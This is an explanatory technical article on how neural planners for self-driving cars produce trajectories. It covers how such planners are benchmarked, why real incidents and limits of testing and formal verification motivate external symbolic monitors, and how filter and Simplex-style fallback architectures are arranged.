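# Symbolic monitoring and external assurance of neural planners in autonomous driving

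## How a neural driving system produces a planned trajectory

In a self-driving car, software does some or all of the driver's work. Cameras, and on many cars radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), record the surroundings. The software uses these recordings to compute a planned trajectory, a timed series of future positions, headings and speeds that usually covers the next few seconds. A low-level controller then operates the steering, throttle and brakes to follow the trajectory. Engineers call the car under discussion the ego vehicle to distinguish it from other road users.

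In many current systems, a neural network called a neural planner outputs the trajectory. Its behaviour comes from millions or billions of learned parameters, and no engineer wrote the rules by which it selects a plan. Developers who need confidence in such a planner can add a monitor, a component that checks each plan while the car drives and can accept it, reject it or raise an alarm. A symbolic monitor checks plans against explicit rules and formulas, such as a minimum distance to the car in front. Anyone who builds or assesses such a monitor needs to know what input it receives, which depends on how the planner works.

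### From separate modules to one trained system

The older design is a modular pipeline. A perception module finds vehicles, people and lanes in the sensor data. A prediction module estimates where the other road users will go, a planning module picks a path and a speed, and a control module carries them out. Each module passes its result to the next in a human-defined format, typically a list of boxes with positions and speeds. In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) credit this design with a clear objective for every module and failures that are relatively easy to interpret.

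They object to the interfaces. A detector can improve its benchmark score in ways that hardly matter for driving, and the planner receives only a delayed, simplified version of the sensor data. If the detector drops a half-hidden cyclist because its confidence fell just below a threshold, the planner cannot recover the faint evidence. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, similarly criticized industrial practice, where most developers at the time ran a separate model for each task. An intermediate design shares one feature extractor among several task-specific outputs. This saves computation, but training the shared features for one task can make them less useful for another, which machine-learning researchers call negative transfer.

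An end-to-end driving system is trained as a whole rather than in separate parts, so an error in the final plan also changes the weights of the earlier stages. Early versions mapped a camera image directly to a steering command. Most later ones output a trajectory, and many of them keep much of their internal structure, so the name is misleading. Guan and colleagues call the term overloaded and apply it to any system whose learned parts serve the final driving behaviour, with or without recognisable stages.

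An intermediate representation is anything the network computes between the sensor input and the plan. It may be readable, such as a list of detected cars, or latent, consisting of arrays of numbers with no assigned meaning.

Most of the training is imitation. Developers feed the network recordings of human driving and penalise the distance between its planned path and the path the human drove. The recordings are plentiful, but they mostly show good driving, so a car that drifts a little from the path a human would take enters situations that are rare in the data, where its errors grow.

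### UniAD, stage by stage

Hu and colleagues' UniAD (Unified Autonomous Driving) is a good example because it keeps most stages of the modular pipeline inside one network. It takes a sequence of images from cameras all around the car. An encoder converts them into a bird's-eye-view (BEV) grid, a map of the ground from above in which each cell holds a vector of learned numbers. The later stages use queries, which are vectors that each represent something such as a car or lane. Each query gathers information from the grid through attention, a learned weighting of the cells by their relevance to that query.

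| Stage | What it outputs | Can a person read it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BEV encoder | A grid of feature vectors over the ground around the car | No |
| TrackFormer | Detected road users, each with an identity that persists from frame to frame | Yes |
| MapFormer | Lanes, dividers, crossings and the drivable area | Yes |
| MotionFormer | Several possible future paths for each road user | Yes |
| OccFormer | For each future time step, which ground cells are occupied and by whom | Yes |
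| Planner | Waypoints for the ego vehicle, up to 3 s ahead | Yes |

MotionFormer forecasts the motion of all road users jointly, including the ego vehicle, because each car's actions affect the others. OccFormer forecasts a shorter period than MotionFormer because predicting a full grid for every time step requires a lot of computation. The planner combines the ego vehicle's query with a navigation command (left, right or straight on), uses the BEV grid again, and decodes the result into waypoints.

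At run time UniAD then corrects these waypoints. If $\hat\tau$ is the trajectory that the network produced and $\hat O^t$ is the predicted occupancy at time step $t$, the correction searches for the trajectory $\tau$ that minimises

$$f(\tau) = \lambda_{coord}\,\lVert \tau - \hat\tau \rVert_2 + \lambda_{obs} \sum_t D(\tau_t, \hat O^t)$$

The coordinate term keeps the result close to the network's own plan. The obstacle term $D$ grows as a waypoint approaches a cell that OccFormer marks as occupied at that moment, and the two $\lambda$ values set the relative weight of the two terms. On nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded driving, Hu and colleagues found that this adjustment lowered the collision rate at 3 s from 1.39 to 1.05 percent but increased the plan's distance from the human's position at 1 s from 0.44 to 0.54 m. The intermediate stages also reduce collisions. A planner without any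 of them had an average collision rate of 0.773 percent, compared with 0.430 percent for the full system.

UniAD is less transparent than its readable outputs make it look. The system decodes boxes and map outlines from the queries, but it passes the queries themselves, which nobody can read, to the next stage. The planner also uses the BEV grid directly. Information about a car can therefore reach the plan even if the car never appears in the list of road users. Hu and colleagues describe a case in which tracking missed objects but the planned trajectory stayed reasonable, and they consider this a strength of the design. Such misses are common. UniAD's tracker had a recall of 0.467 on nuScenes, so it matched fewer than half of the labelled objects.

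Someone checking the plan therefore cannot infer from a car's presence or absence on the display whether the plan allows for it. The occupancy correction is the exception, because its formula specifies how a readable output moves the waypoints. In other designs, the plan depends even less on the readable outputs. *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists among UniAD's successors PARA-Drive, which is fully parallel, so it produces the readable outputs alongside the plan instead of feeding them into the planner.

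### Proposing many plans and scoring them

UniAD regresses a single trajectory, trained to be close to the one the human drove. This can cause problems when drivers respond differently to the same situation. Suppose half of all drivers wait behind a parked van and the other half pull out around it. The single trajectory with the smallest average distance to both groups' trajectories may creep forward into the van. A planner can avoid this by proposing many trajectories and then choosing one.

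*Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) describes DrivoR, a small system of this type with roughly 40 million parameters. An image network compresses each of four camera views into 16 vectors, so 64 vectors represent the whole scene, without boxes, lanes or a BEV grid. A trajectory decoder turns these vectors, together with the car's own recent motion and the driving command, into a set of candidate trajectories. Training corrects only the candidate closest to the human trajectory, which leaves the others free to cover different manoeuvres. A separate scoring decoder then uses the same 64 vectors to predict several sub-scores for each finished candidate, and the system selects the one with the highest combined score.

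The sub-scores come from a benchmark called NAVSIM. The paper that introduced it, *NAVSIM* (2024), defines a Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS) between 0 and 1 for each plan:

$$PDMS = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the ego vehicle hits a road user through its own fault, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area.
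- EP (ego progress) compares the distance covered along the route with what a rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, could cover safely.
- TTC (time to collision) drops to 0 if at any moment the car, carrying on at constant speed and heading, would hit something within a set time.
- C (comfort) checks acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, against fixed limits.

A plan that makes 80 percent of the possible progress and meets every other criterion scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or about 0.92. If the time to collision falls too low at any moment, the score drops to 0.50. An at-fault collision with a road user reduces it to 0, however smooth the rest of the drive is. The second version of NAVSIM uses a longer formula. According to *SparseDriveV2* (2026), it adds driving direction and traffic lights to the multiplied terms, and lane keeping and a further comfort measure to the average.

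The formula applies to one scene at a time, and *S2Planner* (2026) warns against applying it to published averages. UniAD's published average sub-scores (97.8, 91.9, 78.8, 92.9 and 100, in the order of the list) would give a PDMS of 79.3, but its actual score is 83.4. Failures tend to cluster in the same scenes, and multiplying the averages counts them more than once.

Computing an exact PDMS requires a recording of what happened next, including where every other road user went. During training, an oracle program uses that recording to compute the true sub-scores, and DrivoR's scorer learns to reproduce them. On the road there is no such recording, so the scorer estimates the PDMS from the same camera features used to produce the plan. The estimate therefore cannot serve as an independent check.

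Kim, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDrive*, make the scoring finer. SafeDrive starts from 256 standard trajectories, obtained by clustering human driving, refines them and keeps the 128 with the best rough scores. For each of these it predicts how the surrounding road users would move if the ego vehicle followed it. A further network then estimates, for each road user $i$ and each future time step $h$, the probability $p^{i,j}(h)$ that candidate $j$ stays clear of a collision. The candidate's collision score is the product of them all:

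$$P^{j} = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \prod_{h=1}^{H} p^{i,j}(h)$$

A companion score does the same for the drivable area, sampling nine points on the outline and centre of the car at each step. On NAVSIM the plan covers 4 s in eight steps. These scores improve on a single score for the whole scene because they identify a particular road user at a particular moment. Kim and colleagues show a case in which the candidate with the best rough score collides, while the one selected using the finer scores is safe.

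They report 61 collisions in 12,146 test scenes. They also call their scores proxies, not formal guarantees, and a simple calculation supports that caution. With ten road users and eight steps, multiplying eighty separate estimates of 0.999 gives 0.92. This product can rank candidates in one scene, but it does not give the probability of avoiding a crash because it treats every moment as independent of the one before.

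### Reasoning in words, then a trajectory

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes in images and text and outputs text and movement. NVIDIA publishes Alpamayo, an open family of VLAs for driving. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the design as one sequence of camera images, the ego vehicle's recent motion, written reasoning, and then the trajectory, with each part conditioned on everything before it.

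A large vision-language model, the backbone, writes the reasoning. NVIDIA calls this text a Chain of Causation and trained the model on examples with a fixed structure. Each example names at most one decision about speed and one about steering, both from a closed list, and then the observed causes of those decisions. One decision on the list is "lead obstacle following", defined as keeping a safe time gap to the vehicle ahead, though the definition does not specify how many seconds are safe. A smaller network, the action expert, produces the trajectory. It starts from random noise and transforms it in several steps into a plan that fits the scene and the reasoning. Because the noise differs from run to run, the same scene can yield different plans.

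The trajectory depends only partly on the written reasoning. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the action expert attends to the backbone's entire stored internal state, which covers the images, the motion history and the prompt as well as the written reasoning. As with UniAD's object list, the written reasoning can influence the plan, but other information can reach the plan without passing through it. Experiments are needed to determine whether the written reasoning reliably accounts for the plan.

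Version 1.5 has about 10 billion parameters. According to NVIDIA, 8.2 billion are in the backbone and 2.3 billion in the action expert, and the model outputs 64 waypoints over 6.4 s. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), an overview of the model family, adds a 34-billion-parameter model, Alpamayo 2 Super, whose weights came out in August 2026. The overview describes the models as teachers that run in the cloud, from which developers train compact student models for the car. The original *Alpamayo-R1* paper, however, reported road tests on a vehicle, with a delay of 99 milliseconds from input to plan. In a production car, the monitor would still most likely check a student model's plans, and evidence about the teacher does not automatically apply to the student.

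### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

A planner's score means little unless the reader knows what type of test produced it. In an open-loop test, the planner receives a recorded scene and outputs a plan, which the tester compares with the recording. The plan does not affect what the planner sees next. In a closed-loop test, in a simulator or on a road, the car executes the plan, and the next camera images show the consequences. NVIDIA illustrates the difference with a lane change in its developer guide to Alpamayo 2 Super. In an open-loop replay, the car in the adjacent lane may continue along its recorded path regardless of the lane change. In a closed-loop simulation with reactive traffic, that car can brake, and the planner then has to respond.

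The usual open-loop measure is displacement error, the distance between planned and human positions. *NAVSIM* gives two reasons to distrust it. The measure penalizes safe plans that differ from the human's, and a network that received no camera images achieved the lowest displacement errors of its time on nuScenes, where about three quarters of the scenes involve driving straight. *NAVSIM* uses harder scenes and a different score, PDMS. On unfiltered data, holding speed and heading constant scored 79 percent, compared with 91 percent for human drivers. Removing easy scenes and faulty annotations lowered the first score to 22 percent and raised the human score to 95 percent.

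NAVSIM falls between open-loop and closed-loop testing. The planner produces one plan per scene, and a simulated controller drives that plan for 4 s while other road users follow their recorded paths. *FlowR2A* (2026) specifies that this simulation yields 41 states at intervals of 0.1 s. *FlowR2A* calls the resulting score closed-loop, whereas Kim and colleagues classify the evaluation as open-loop. Open-loop is the safer label because the other road users never react and the planner receives no new observations. Even so, when the benchmark's developers compared the metrics across a range of planners, PDMS tracked closed-loop results better than displacement error did.

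A planner with a near-human PDMS can still drive far worse than a human. DrivoR, with extra training data, reaches a PDMS of 94.6, compared with 94.8 for human drivers. On HUGSIM, a photorealistic closed-loop simulator, Kirby and colleagues report that DrivoR has an average route completion of 49.8 and an overall driving score of 35.7. SafeDrive scores 91.6 on NAVSIM but successfully completes only 42.4 percent of the routes on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 deliberately difficult simulated routes, compared with 16.4 percent for UniAD. These routes are much harder than ordinary traffic, so little can be inferred from the figures about crash rates on real roads.

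### The plan as data

These different planners all produce the same kind of output. DrivoR's plan is a list of poses $(x, y, \theta)$ at equal time intervals, where $x$ is the distance forward, $y$ is the distance sideways and $\theta$ is the heading, measured from where the car is when it plans. SafeDrive's plan has eight steps and Alpamayo's has 64.

Inside Alpamayo the plan has a second form. NVIDIA found that training on raw positions suffers from sensor noise, so the network predicts an acceleration $a$ and a curvature $\kappa$ (how tightly the path bends) for each step of $\Delta T = 0.1$ s. A simple vehicle model then turns them into speed $v$, heading and position:

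$$v^{i+1} = v^i + \Delta T\, a^i$$

$$\theta^{i+1} = \theta^i + \Delta T\, \kappa^i v^i + \tfrac{\Delta T^2}{2}\, \kappa^i a^i$$

$$x^{i+1} = x^i + \Delta T\,\frac{v_x^i + v_x^{i+1}}{2}$$

Here $v_x = v\cos\theta$ is the car's speed along the $x$ axis, and the car moves along that axis at the average of $v_x$ over the step. The equation for $y$ uses $v\sin\theta$ in the same way. In a plan of this form, the car cannot slide sideways or jump, but the equations alone do not limit how hard it brakes or corners.

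Outside checking is possible because the network's output at each moment is 64 rows of three numbers, each with a physical meaning and a unit. Nobody can tell what the network will do at the next junction by reading its 10 billion parameters, but a program can use these numbers to compute speeds and accelerations, lay the path over a map, and measure the distance to another car at every step. The program does not need access to the network, and it also works on the output of a different network after an update.

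When trajectory points are half a second apart, as in SafeDrive, a car travelling at 20 m/s covers 10 m between them, so a program that checks the trajectory has to fill in the motion between points. The car also rarely drives a plan to its end. In closed-loop benchmarks, the planner commonly produces a new plan ten times a second, so the car executes only the first tenth of a second of each one.

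A simple scene shows what a plan contains and what it lacks. The ego vehicle follows another car on a straight road. The gap, from front bumper to rear bumper, is 45 m, and both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The planner outputs a plan in the Alpamayo format that holds this speed, so every acceleration and every curvature is zero and the vehicle model adds 2 m per step. Five of the 64 rows look like this, with the gap added on the assumption that the car ahead also holds its speed:

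| Time (s) | x (m) | y (m) | Heading (rad) | Gap to the car ahead (m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| 1.0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| 2.0 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| 4.0 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| 6.4 | 128 | 0 | 0 | 45 |

The last column requires a measurement of the other car and an assumption about its driver, which the monitor must get from outside the plan. The ego vehicle is 2.25 s behind (45 m divided by 20 m/s). Over the first 4 s, the plan would score very well on NAVSIM because the car avoids collisions, stays on the road and drives with perfect comfort, and there is no finite time to collision, since the gap is not closing. The plan would score the same with a gap of 10 m, provided the recorded driver ahead did not brake.

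## Why the plan is checked from outside the network

In the car-following example, a short program outside the network could measure a gap of 10 m, calculate that the ego vehicle is only half a second behind, and reject a plan that NAVSIM would score highly. The argument for adding such a program has three premises: neural planners sometimes produce unsafe plans, testing cannot find all of these failures in advance, and nobody can yet prove that a whole planner is free of them. If all three hold, something other than the planner has to catch the unsafe plans while the car drives. Guan and colleagues call this task runtime safety assurance and count it among the open problems of end-to-end driving.

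### Unsafe plans in unfamiliar scenes

Closed-loop benchmarks often test planners on the kinds of scenes they were trained on, so a high score may partly reflect memorization. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) measures how much performance drops when the scene is new. It uses 200 short routes, averaging 219 m in length, arranged in 100 pairs in the driving simulator CARLA. Both routes in a pair have the same stretch of road, traffic and destination. One contains a standard CARLA scenario, and the other introduces a single unfamiliar change, such as an animal crossing the road in place of a pedestrian. The difference between the two scores measures the effect of that change.

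They ran seven learned planners on these routes and combined each planner's driving score and success rate into a harmonic mean, which is low if either number is low. On the unfamiliar routes it fell by 16.3 percent on average, and the success rate alone fell by 22.8 percent. UniAD's harmonic mean dropped from 41.2 to 33.9. The type of change mattered a great deal, as the results for the four planners that did well on the familiar routes show:

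| Change | Example | Average drop in harmonic mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Irrelevant objects | Roadworks in a neighbouring lane | Minor |
| Unfamiliar reason to slow down | Animal crossing the road | 7.2% |
| Unfamiliar obstacle to steer around | Parked car at an odd angle | 33.6% |
| Behaviour that is rare in training | Waiting at a completely blocked road | 53.6% |

A monitor could catch some of the individual failures. On a blocked road, a planner called TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle ahead but still planned to drive on at full speed. A program that compared the planner's list of detected objects with its plan would have found the conflict. In other scenes, TransFuser++ did not detect a large obstacle that was clear in the lidar data, so the program's check would not have included the obstacle.

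Better perception would not have prevented all the failures either. PlanT 2.0 receives the true position of every object from the simulator, yet its score at a construction site fell from 100 to 0 when the researchers removed the traffic cones and left only the large warning sign. SimLingo, a planner that also describes its driving in words, collided in 87 percent of the scenes where pedestrians walked along the lane, and its descriptions often included a car or cyclist that did not exist.

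All of these are research planners running in one simulator, and Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation. They also ran a rule-based driving program, which lost only 1.7 percent on the unfamiliar routes. This is weak evidence for rules, because they had extended the program to handle these scenes and the simulator gave it perfect information.

### Unsafe manoeuvres on public roads

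In October 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a system that steers, accelerates and brakes but requires an attentive driver. The document that opened it, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries in total. In most, the car entered a junction against a red light or moved into a lane of oncoming traffic. In at least some of the red-light crashes, the car appears to have stopped completely before driving on. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, so the fault may be repeatable. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem at that junction.

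The document does not identify a cause. Some drivers complained that the car failed to detect the signal correctly or displayed the wrong colour, which would be a perception failure. A car that recognises a red light, stops and then sets off anyway has a planning failure. NHTSA told Tesla in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) that it intends to examine both detection and response. Most of the 58 reports are complaints from vehicle owners, and the document gives no mileage, so it cannot show how often these failures occur.

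Waymo's driverless taxis have repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo attributed the incidents partly to a software issue that could make a car slow or stop for the bus and then drive on, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The company updated its software on 17 November 2025 and issued a formal recall the following month.

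The violations continued, and at least one also involved an error by a remote human assistant. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and prompted the assistant to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

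A rule against passing a school bus with its stop arm out is easy to write, but it would have prevented the January violation only if the monitor had its own correct information about the stop arm. A monitor that relied on the remote assistant's answer would have accepted the plan.

### What test driving can and cannot show

Suppose a developer wants to show that its cars cause fewer than one death per 100 million miles, a rate close to the US average for human drivers. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the probability of driving $n$ miles without one is $e^{-\lambda n}$. For 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below $\lambda$, this probability must be at most 0.05:

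$$n \ge \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda} = \frac{3.0}{10^{-8}} \approx 300 \text{ million miles}$$

All of those miles must be free of deaths. If one death occurs, the same method requires about 474 million miles.

Few fleets drive that far. Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and were adding about 2 million a week, according to NHTSA figures in The Independent's *Waymo under investigation after report self-driving taxis didn’t stop for school bus*. At that pace, 300 million miles take almost three years. Safer roads require more test driving. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) cites an estimate of 6.62 billion test kilometres for an interstate with one fatal accident per 662 million km. Human drivers would have about ten fatal accidents over that distance, so a fleet with four or fewer would show a statistically significant improvement.

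These calculations treat every mile as evidence about the same system, but developers keep changing their software. A version used for one month at Waymo's 2025 pace would collect fewer than 9 million miles. If the update that introduced it made all earlier miles irrelevant, a month without a death would show only that the death rate was below about 35 per 100 million miles. If every earlier mile still counted, a developer could replace the entire planner and keep its safety record. It is reasonable to give earlier miles partial weight, depending on what the update changed. This is hard to establish for a network trained as a whole, because retraining can alter weights throughout it and engineers cannot simply point to the parts that stayed the same.

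An update may also fail to fix the fault it targets. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA is investigating whether Waymo's school-bus update worked, because most of the known incidents happened after the company finished installing it. Waymo says it has considerably improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March 2026.

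Test mileage is better for estimating the rates of common events than of rare ones. Injury crashes are far more frequent than deaths, so a fleet can estimate their rate much sooner. But a good average does not show that the system handles every situation well. NHTSA opened its school-bus inquiry only after Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles.

Simulation is cheaper than driving, but random simulation also misses rare failures. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, simulated a quadcopter flying past an obstacle a million times and found seven collisions. With 100,000 runs, they would have had about an even chance of finding none. A tester can search more efficiently by constructing difficult scenes, as in *Fail2Drive*, but somebody has to think of each type of scene first.

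### How far mathematical proof has come

A test runs a network on selected inputs, whereas a formal proof covers every input in a mathematically defined set. The usual method, bound propagation, starts with a range for each input and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain the output. For example, a ReLU neuron might compute $2a - b$ and output the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. If $a$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3, the output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. If the range at the end of the network stays within a safe limit, the network's output is safe for every input in the set.

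The calculated range can be wider than the true one but never narrower. The simplest version of the method tracks each neuron separately and ignores how their values are related. If two neurons both output the same number $x$, which lies between 0 and 1, it gives a range of −1 to 1 for their difference, although the difference is always 0. Better methods such as CROWN track linear relationships and avoid this error, but they still have to approximate many of the ReLUs. In a large network, these approximations can add up and make the range too wide to be useful, even though it is still correct.

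Ghalan and colleagues applied CROWN to four small networks that steer a simulated car from camera images while a separate controller holds the speed at 20 mph. They trained two of the networks in clear conditions only and the other two in clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. At each position along the road they rendered one clear image and one degraded image, then considered every blend of the two:

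$$x(s) = x^{clear} + s\,(x^{cond} - x^{clear}), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

A single number, $s$, describes the strength of the disturbance, so the verifier does not have to treat thousands of pixels as independent. The verifier calculates how far the steering can drift from the network's output in clear conditions. The car has 0.67 m of room on either side of its lane. According to a simple vehicle model, the average steering drift must therefore stay within 1.2 percent of the maximum steering angle, or about 0.84 degrees.

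On a simulated highway, the verifier's result matched the simulated driving in all six cases with a disturbance. On an urban road, it matched in four of six. In the other two, the car stayed in its lane in fog and at night, but the verifier did not issue a certificate. The proof had to cover disturbances whose strength varies from one position to the next, whereas each test lap used a single strength throughout. With ten possible strengths at each of 133 positions, driving every combination would take $10^{133}$ laps. The calculation covers all of them in a few minutes.

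Ghalan and colleagues also report preliminary evidence of failures between the test conditions. For a network trained only in clear conditions, the calculated steering drift in low sun was 0.37 times the limit at full strength but peaked at 1.87 times the limit at $s = 0.60$. The car left its lane in the low-sun tests, but those tests used full strength, where the calculated drift was within the limit, so the peak at 0.60 does not explain the observed failures. The researchers have not yet driven the car at intermediate strengths.

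The proof also covers much less than safe driving. The networks did not control speed, the researchers excluded junctions, and the safety limit did not account for other road users. Only the bound on steering is proven. To get from steering drift to lane departure, the researchers assumed that an error lasts 1.85 s, a value they had fitted to earlier test laps.

The largest of these networks has about 102,000 ReLU neurons, yet Nath and colleagues put the practical limit of verification at a few hundred. They consider a harder problem, in which a network controls a vehicle over many steps. Each output affects the next input, so the excess width in the ranges can grow with each step. Generative planners, which produce varied plans from images or text, often have millions of neurons, and the researchers do not try to verify them.

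One approach verifies a small controller that follows the planner's output. The planner first produces a fixed trajectory, and the controller, a network with two hidden layers of eight neurons each, steers the vehicle along it. The verifier calculates a reachable set, which contains all the states the vehicle could be in at each step, given a range of starting states and a limit on outside disturbances. If the set avoids every obstacle and ends at the goal, the trajectory goes into a library. During operation, the vehicle follows the stored trajectory closest to the one the planner proposes.

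In a two-dimensional quadcopter simulation, 94.4 percent of one planner's 126 uncertified plans were safe when the controller followed them. Certified plans are guaranteed to be safe for every starting state in the chosen range, provided the vehicle model and the disturbance limit are correct. The calculations took one to two minutes for the simpler vehicles and 36 minutes for a three-dimensional quadcopter, whereas a car may replan ten times a second. The tests covered unicycle and quadcopter models and a small wheeled robot, but not cars.

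Defining what to prove would still be a problem with faster computers. A proof that a planner never hits a cyclist would need a mathematical description of every camera image that could contain a cyclist. Ghalan and colleagues regard this kind of modelling, more than the calculation, as the main obstacle. A set of pixel changes large enough to include night-time images also includes images that no camera could produce. The distance between a planned position and a cyclist's measured position is much easier to define, but a check based on it depends on the measurement being right.

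### The case against separate rules

The three premises are reasonably well supported, but they show only that dangerous failures can remain undetected, not that a separate check would catch them. A monitor helps only if it is right often enough when the planner is wrong and prevents more harm than its false alarms cause.

Some developers expect more from a better planner than from extra rules. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, has said that the company's earlier modular design was easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Tesla replaced that design with an end-to-end system. Wayve trains a single network for the whole driving task and argues that it adapts more easily to new cities. Both companies appeal to the "Bitter Lesson", the observation that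 simple methods with more data and computing power often beat carefully engineered ones. Waymo keeps separate modules, partly because it considers a black-box system hard to validate. But its co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov agrees that nobody can list all the variables that matter for good driving.

This objection partly applies to monitors too. Crossing a double yellow line is one of the violations in NHTSA's Tesla inquiry, so a monitor might reject any plan that does it. If a broken-down lorry blocks the lane, however, crossing the line may be sensible, and the rule would leave the car stuck. Engineers can add an exception, but they then need to define when it applies across the same endless variety of situations that the planner faces. An unnecessary emergency stop can also cause a rear-end collision. Developers might prevent more crashes if they spent the time collecting and labelling difficult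 scenes instead of writing rules, since new training data can improve behaviour in many situations at once.

The objection is stronger against rules that generate the driving than against rules that only check it, because a monitor does not need a complete definition of good driving. It can check only for plans that are wrong in almost any circumstances, such as driving at full speed into a vehicle the system has already detected. Whether such plans account for a large share of serious crashes is an empirical question.

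*Fail2Drive* does not settle whether more data would be enough. SimLingo builds on a pretrained vision-language model, yet its harmonic mean still fell by 23.1 percent, more than the average. But none of the seven planners had the driving data of a large commercial fleet. The developers may also disagree less than their public statements suggest. Wayve's diagram of its system includes a "safety expert sub-system", although Understanding AI could not find out how it works.

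### Evidence that would decide between the views

The most direct evidence would come from running the same planner on the same routes with and without a monitor. The comparison has to count crashes the monitor causes as well as those it prevents, and include ordinary traffic, where most false alarms would occur.

Developers could test the argument for more data by training versions of one planner on increasing amounts of data and running them all on scenes outside their training data. If failures became rare with more data and the remaining ones were too subtle for a simple rule to catch, a separate rule-based check would add little. The case for a monitor would be much stronger if even the version trained on the most data sometimes drove into obstacles it had detected.

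Crash investigations could help test a proposed rule if they recorded what the car detected and planned at each moment. An investigator could then apply the rule to the recording and see whether the rule would have rejected the plan in time. NHTSA's opening document on Tesla contains no such data.

Published fleet statistics are less useful for this purpose. Waymo reports a fivefold reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers, but that is the company's own figure. Tesla's figures are disputed. Senator Markey's office (2026), citing a Reuters investigation, wrote to NHTSA that the company appeared to have promoted FSD with misleading and incomplete safety statistics. Even reliable figures would not isolate the effect of rules, because the two companies' fleets also differ in sensors, roads and human supervision.

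## Choosing where the check sits and how independent it is

How well a monitor protects against the planner's mistakes depends on its rules, the sensors it uses, the computer that runs it and what the car can do in place of a rejected plan. Most designs start by dividing the work between what safety engineers call a doer and a checker. The doer, here the neural planner, produces the plans. The checker, here the monitor, only has to recognise unsafe ones, so engineers can keep it small enough to inspect and test thoroughly.

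### A filter behind the planner

In the simplest arrangement, the monitor sits between the planner and the low-level controller and passes on only the plans it accepts. It needs a fallback plan or controller to take over after a rejection, because a car moving at speed always needs a plan to follow.

*SafetyNet* (2021) compares a learned planner in simulation with and without a rule-based layer that can replace its plans. The layer reduced collisions by 95 percent, close calls by 40 percent and uncomfortable braking by 92 percent, but passive behaviour rose by 29.5 percent because the car drove more cautiously. The layer replaced plans mainly for simple reasons, such as when a plan left the drivable surface, touched another road user's predicted path or required an impossible steering movement. The result supports basic checks of geometry and physics, but it is weaker evidence about real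 roads, where the layer must also handle sensor errors that a simulator may leave out.

*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) builds such checks into a decision-making program with several fallbacks. If a new plan fails, the car can continue with the last plan, then try a fail-safe trajectory, and finally make an emergency stop. The emergency stop skips the check because there is no further fallback, so it has to be simple and work without knowledge of the scene.

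A filter that checks only the plan can still let the car reach a state where no fallback can prevent a collision. For example, a plan may be free of collisions for its full 4 s but end just short of a stationary lorry with the car still travelling at 20 m/s.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture avoids this problem by basing the decision to switch on what the fallback can still do. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts: an advanced controller that is not fully trusted, a simple trusted controller, and a monitor that switches between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two sets of controls and identifies the switching rule as the main difficulty, since the instructor has to step in while braking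 still helps.

Suppose the car approaches the stationary lorry at $v = 20$ m/s, and the trusted controller takes $t = 0.2$ s to react and then brakes at $b = 6$ m/s². It needs a distance of

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2b} = 4 + 33.3 \approx 37 \text{ m}$$

If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car can cover another 2 m between checks, so the monitor must switch while the gap to the lorry is still at least 39 m. It switches even if the neural planner would have steered safely around the lorry a moment later. This is one source of false alarms, or rejections of safe plans.

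For simple machines, engineers can calculate the set of states from which the trusted controller will recover. Nesti and colleagues did this for an inverted pendulum on a rotating arm, using a method that may underestimate the set but never overestimates it. For a small rover with a camera and lidar, they instead set limits on speed and distance from obstacles. A car in traffic is much more like the rover than the pendulum, because no manageable set of equations covers everything that could make its situation unsafe.

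The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the neural planner. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional version, the trusted controller stays in charge for good after taking over. A car with this rule would rarely complete a journey on its neural planner. The version in their paper can switch back, as can the one in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), which waits until the system is safe and stable. If the threshold were the same in both directions, the car might alternate rapidly between the two controllers, so the thresholds should differ. The monitor in the example could switch to the trusted controller at 39 m and switch back only when the gap exceeds 60 m.

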